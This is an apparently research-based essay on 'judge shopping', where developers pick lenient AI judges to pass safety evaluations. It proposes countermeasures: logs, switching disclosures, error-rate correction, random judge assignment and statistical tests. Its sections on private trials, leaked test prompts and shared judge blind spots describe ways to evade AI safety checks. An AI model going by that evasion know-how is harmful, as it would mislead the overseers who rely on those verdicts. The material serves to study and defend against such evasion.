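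More than a quarter of the false results did carry over, and nobody has tested the method on safety verdicts. The next model might also be a poor judge, so Thomas and colleagues let the researcher set minimum standards in advance, such as a benchmark score or a maximum rate of invalid answers, and move to the model after it if it fails. A developer that needs a verdict this week can't always wait for a new release, so the method suits annual audits better than tests just before a launch.

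### Logging the runs

A log of requests to the judge shows whether the developer followed its registered plan. A company that sells access to a judge already counts requests for billing, so a basic log should cost little. Each entry should record the judge's version, the time, hashes of the prompt and outputs, and the verdict. It should also record whether the program could read the judge's answer and what the program did if it couldn't, because otherwise a developer could discard unwelcome verdicts as technical failures. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes this information among the things that make a judge auditable.

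The log needs protection from alteration by whoever keeps it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes one way to do this for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. The judge runs in secure hardware, an isolated part of a chip that can prove which software it loaded. The hardware signs a record that the judge assessed the submitted file using the approved model, rubric and prompt, and the record goes into a log where any later deletion or change is detectable. An outsider can check all this without seeing the model.

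A host might also run a cheaper model than the one it sold. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes an audit in which the host publishes a hash of its model and auditors pose as ordinary customers. After receiving an answer, the auditors reveal themselves and demand a mathematical proof that the promised model produced it. The host doesn't know in advance which answers it will have to prove.

Developers use judges daily while they build systems, so logs will contain many innocent runs, and a reader could learn very little from a total of, say, 3,000. Carro and colleagues suggest that developers declare in advance which tests they will use to track progress and which will assess the finished system. The published count could then cover every judge configuration that graded the finished system or a near copy of it. Readers could use that count to adjust the result for the number of attempts.

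### Switching disclosures for judges

US companies that change auditors must report the change but don't have to say why, and the old auditor usually doesn't give an opinion on the new accounts. A disclosure for switching AI judges can fill both gaps. It would include the reason for the switch, the share of the same replies that each judge marked unsafe, and the number of replies that only the old judge or only the new one marked unsafe.

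In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Two of the three new versions were more lenient on average than the old ones, although many people expect newer judges to be stricter.

The new Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, but it was also much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. The new Gemma model looked stricter on a small set of constructed examples, but on ordinary proposals the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score but wrote a different explanation for each one, so someone reading its explanations would not have noticed the problem.

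Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change:

| What changed | How it shows | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The new judge scores everything higher or lower | The average moves but the order stays the same | Adjust the scores |
| The new judge ranks outputs differently | Many pairs swap places | Grade the old outputs again |
| The new judge barely distinguishes outputs | Most scores are identical | Don't use it |

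They estimate that about 200 judge calls on well-chosen examples are enough to tell these cases apart. Safety judges usually give a yes or no instead of a score, so the number of calls needed could be quite different. The Gemma result also suggests that a disclosure should use ordinary outputs from the developer's own system, not only examples written to test judges.

Sometimes a developer has to switch judges because the host has retired the old version. If the log and outputs survive, the developer can run the new judge on last year's outputs and compare its verdicts with the old judge's. The old judge's verdicts on this year's outputs then have to be predicted from the differences between the two sets of verdicts, much as Lennox predicted audit opinions. Hosts could make this prediction unnecessary by keeping registered versions available to auditors for a few years.

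A judge can also change without announcement. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regularly rerunning the judge on a fixed set of outputs that people have labelled. If the system's unsafe rate falls and the judge's verdicts on the fixed set have also shifted, the judge has probably changed. If those verdicts haven't shifted, the system has probably improved.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

A disclosure may show that the old judge reported 9.0% and the new one 4.1% on the same outputs. Either figure could be closer to the truth, and agreement between judges can't settle which, so people have to read some of the outputs.

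They can use them to estimate two numbers. Sensitivity, s, is the share of unsafe replies that the judge marks unsafe. Specificity, c, is the share of safe replies that it marks safe. If the true unsafe rate is u, the judge will on average report

r = s × u + (1 − c) × (1 − u).

The replies a judge flags include both the unsafe replies it catches and its false alarms. Suppose a system gives 10,000 replies, of which 800 are unsafe. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 catches 720 of the unsafe replies and wrongly flags 184 of the 9,200 safe ones, for a total of 904, or 9.0% of all replies. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.99 catches 320 and wrongly flags 92, for a total of 412, or 4.1%. If the limit is 5%, the developer can pass by choosing the second judge, which misses 480 of the 800 unsafe replies.

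Rearranging the equation to solve for u gives

u = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

This is (0.0904 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.08 for the first judge and (0.0412 − 0.01)/0.39 = 0.08 for the second. Once the two error rates are known, choosing the lenient judge no longer lowers the result. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. The formula requires s + c to be greater than 1, meaning the judge does better than guessing.

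### How precise the correction is

In practice s and c are estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. With n judged replies, and human labels for m₁ unsafe and m₀ safe ones, it is

[ r(1 − r)/n + u² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − u)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ ] / (s + c − 1)².

A weak judge gives a less precise estimate because its divisor is smaller. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so every source of noise is divided by 0.88 for the first judge and by 0.39 for the second. Judging more replies shrinks only the first term of the variance, and reducing the other two requires more human labels.

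A second method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average score and adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on the labelled replies. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the example of a judge that favours long answers. The user doesn't have to know about this bias to correct for it, because the labelled sample shows how far off the judge is.

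The table shows each method's approximate standard error, in percentage points, when people label a random 200 of the 10,000 replies above. About 16 of those 200 would be unsafe.

| Method | Judge with sensitivity 0.90 | Judge with sensitivity 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels only | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Error-rate correction | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Human–judge difference | 1.2 | 1.7 |

With the weaker judge, the error-rate correction is worse than using the 200 labels alone. This can also happen with real judges. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges made the correction more precise than human labels alone on human votes from Chatbot Arena, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

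The difference method does better in this table but depends more on where the labels come from. If the people labeled an existing collection in which half the replies are unsafe, the weaker judge would miss far more harm, and the difference method would raise that judge's 4.1% to about 34%. The error-rate correction would still give 8%, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both sets of replies. So the difference method is the better choice when people label a random sample of the replies being tested, and the error-rate correction is safer for labels from elsewhere.

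*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a judge's error rates often change with the model, attack and topic. If the first judge caught 70% of one system's unsafe replies but the developer corrected for the usual 90%, the corrected unsafe rate would be 6.2% instead of 8%. The human labels should therefore come from the system under test and be collected again after any large change to it.

The labellers make mistakes too. Suppose they catch every unsafe reply but wrongly mark 2% of safe ones as unsafe. They would measure an unsafe rate of 9.8%, and the "corrected" rate would also be 9.8%, because the correction only recovers what the labellers would have found. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to remove such errors when their rates are known. The method only works if people and the judge make mistakes independently, and a persuasive reply that hides its harm may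 well fool both.

A developer could still shop among corrected results, because some will be low by luck, and a weak judge gives noisier results to choose from. The pass rule can remove the advantage of using a weak judge by requiring the top of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to be below the limit. For a safe system with a true rate of 3% and the same 200 labels, the top of the interval after the error-rate correction would average about 5.0% with the first judge and 6.9% with the second, so the developer would want the more accurate judge. Even with that judge, the system would fail about half the time, which would also give the developer a reason to pay for more labels.

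### Drawing the judge at random

An independent body could assign judges at random instead of letting the developer choose, as Gujarat did with pollution auditors. But without the correction, the verdict would depend on which judge was drawn, since at a 5% limit two of the seven PwC judges would pass models that the other five would fail. The pool should include only judges that meet a minimum accuracy on human-labelled replies, and the correction should then remove most of the remaining differences.

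The body should draw the judge only after the developer has submitted the final system, because otherwise the developer could adjust the system to suit the judge. The draw must also be binding, because a developer that could withdraw after learning which judge it had drawn, then resubmit a slightly changed system, would be shopping again. The registry should therefore publish every draw and its outcome, even if the developer withdraws. The body should also exclude any judges the developer made from that developer's draw.

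Random assignment makes the most sense where a false pass could do serious harm. A company testing a customer-service chatbot could reasonably choose its own judge, as long as it registered the choice.

### Testing a whole market for shopping

Where developers choose their judges, a regulator can test whether they tend to choose lenient ones. Unlike Lennox, the regulator can observe most of the verdicts that the unchosen judges would have given, instead of estimating them.

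Suppose 40 developers each choose one of five approved judges. The regulator runs all five on each developer's outputs and notes which one reports the lowest unsafe rate. It finds that 18 developers chose the judge that was most lenient on their outputs. If the choices had nothing to do with leniency, about one in five, or 8 of the 40, would have done so.

The probability of at least 18 matches by chance is

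P(X ≥ 18) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 18 to 40,

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k developers out of 40. The sum is 0.00030, or about once in 3,300 tries. In this example, then, developers' choices were almost certainly related to leniency, provided that three assumptions hold.

The most doubtful assumption is that chance predicts one match in five, because one judge may be both popular and lenient. Suppose half the developers choose that judge because it is cheap, it is the most lenient judge for 60% of all developers, and the other four judges split the remainder equally in both cases. Chance would then produce 14 matches on average, and 18 or more would occur about 12% of the time. This could easily happen with real judges, since the disagreements that Jeon and colleagues measured were systematic.

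The regulator can allow for this by shuffling the choices. A computer reassigns the 40 chosen judges among the developers thousands of times, keeping the number of times each judge is chosen the same, and counts the matches each time. If the real count is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, developers are choosing judges that are lenient on their own outputs in particular. The shuffled test can't detect all the developers choosing a single judge that is lenient on all outputs, because every shuffle would give the same number of matches. A regulator should therefore run both the simple and shuffled tests. If only the simple test finds an excess of matches, the regulator should investigate why developers chose the popular judge so often.

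The calculation also assumes that developers choose independently. If ten consultants each picked a judge for four similar clients, there would be only ten independent choices. The evidence would then be about as strong as four or five matches in ten. Chance produces at least four matches 12% of the time and at least five 3% of the time.

Finally, the test assumes that nothing except shopping links a developer to its most lenient judge. Two other explanations are plausible:

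- The developer may have used the same judge during training. The system would then have learned to produce replies that this judge approves of. That is not shopping, but the verdict is no more trustworthy.
- The judge may be the most accurate one for that kind of output. A medical company might choose a judge that understands medicine and therefore raises fewer false alarms.

Human labels can test the second explanation. If the chosen judges report lower rates because they flag fewer safe replies, the developers have chosen well. If the chosen judges miss more unsafe replies than the rejected ones do, choosing them has made the published results less reliable, whatever the developers intended.

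The size of the excess gives a rough estimate of how common shopping is. If some developers always pick their most lenient judge and the rest match one time in five, 18 matches among 40 developers imply that about 31% are shopping. With so few developers, the data are consistent with anything from about 12% to 52%. The test can also miss rarer shopping. If one developer in ten shopped, it would find a significant excess (13 matches or more) only about a third of the time.

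Like Lennox's model, it can't identify individual shoppers, since five or six of the 18 would have matched by coincidence. A match could justify looking at a developer's log and registrations, but not penalizing the developer.

### Private trials on the developer's own computers

The most obvious way to evade the scheme is to download a judge and run it privately, where no host will log it. At the prices Jeon and colleagues list, reading 1,000 replies of 2,000 tokens each (roughly 1,500 words) costs only about $6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30 cents with GPT-4o-mini. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests tracking companies' computing power to find systems they have hidden from auditors, but that would not reveal a $6 run. It also suggests protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers, which are more likely to help.

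Fresh test prompts reduce what a developer can gain by trying judges privately. Suppose ten judges differ persistently in the rates they report, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each test adds random noise with the same standard deviation. For a system with a true rate of 8%, the lowest of ten private results would average about 3.6%. If the developer registers that judge and an outsider then supplies new prompts, the judge would report about 5.8% on average, because new prompts remove the effect of luck but not the judge's leniency. Correcting the result with human labels removes much of the remaining gap, and drawing the judge at random prevents the developer from using what it learned about any one judge.

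Those measures matter more than the log because they work even when nobody detects the private trials. The log is still useful against developers that prefer the strongest commercial judges, because developers can run those judges only through a host.

### Leaked prompts and shared blind spots

Fresh prompts help only if they stay secret. A developer who has seen the test can train its system on it, and a judge's maker who has seen the human-labelled examples can make the judge look more accurate than it is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access. According to Defense One (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, has started a voluntary programme that tests models on unseen data, though its first tasks involve analysing images rather than grading safety.

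Every test exposes some prompts to the developer's system, so the testing body has to keep replacing them. It can check for leaks by mixing old and new prompts. A system that gives unsafe responses to 2% of the old prompts and 8% of equally difficult new ones has probably been trained on the old prompts.

Judges may also share a blind spot. If all five approved judges miss the same kind of harm, they might all report a rate of 3% for a system whose true rate is 8%. A developer would then have no gap to exploit, the switching disclosure would show agreement, and the test for shopping would find nothing, but the system would still pass wrongly. Only people reading a random sample of replies would find the error, and the sample must include replies that every judge marked safe.

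### Confidentiality and cost

Some of this information is dangerous to publish. A public rubric shows attackers what a judge looks for, and replies from a biological-weapons test may contain real instructions. The registry could publish hashes and results while keeping the prompts and outputs private, and auditors could rerun judges in secure hardware. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes that developers and auditors load their models and tests into such hardware and that only the certified results go into a public registry. The technology is still young, and *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions a trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

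Model hosts would also have to cooperate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful material to grade often led to account suspensions. Auditors who rerun rejected judges would need an exemption from these suspensions.

Human labelling is the main expense. Running five judges on 1,000 replies from each of 40 developers would produce 200,000 verdicts, and having the judges read the replies would cost about $1,200 at Claude Sonnet 4.5's price. Having people label 200 replies per developer, at five minutes each, would take about 670 hours, and replies about weapons or cyberattacks need specialists. A regulator with a small budget should spend it on human labels before secure hardware or elaborate logs, because labelling a random sample of replies can expose a false pass even if the developer has evaded every other rule.
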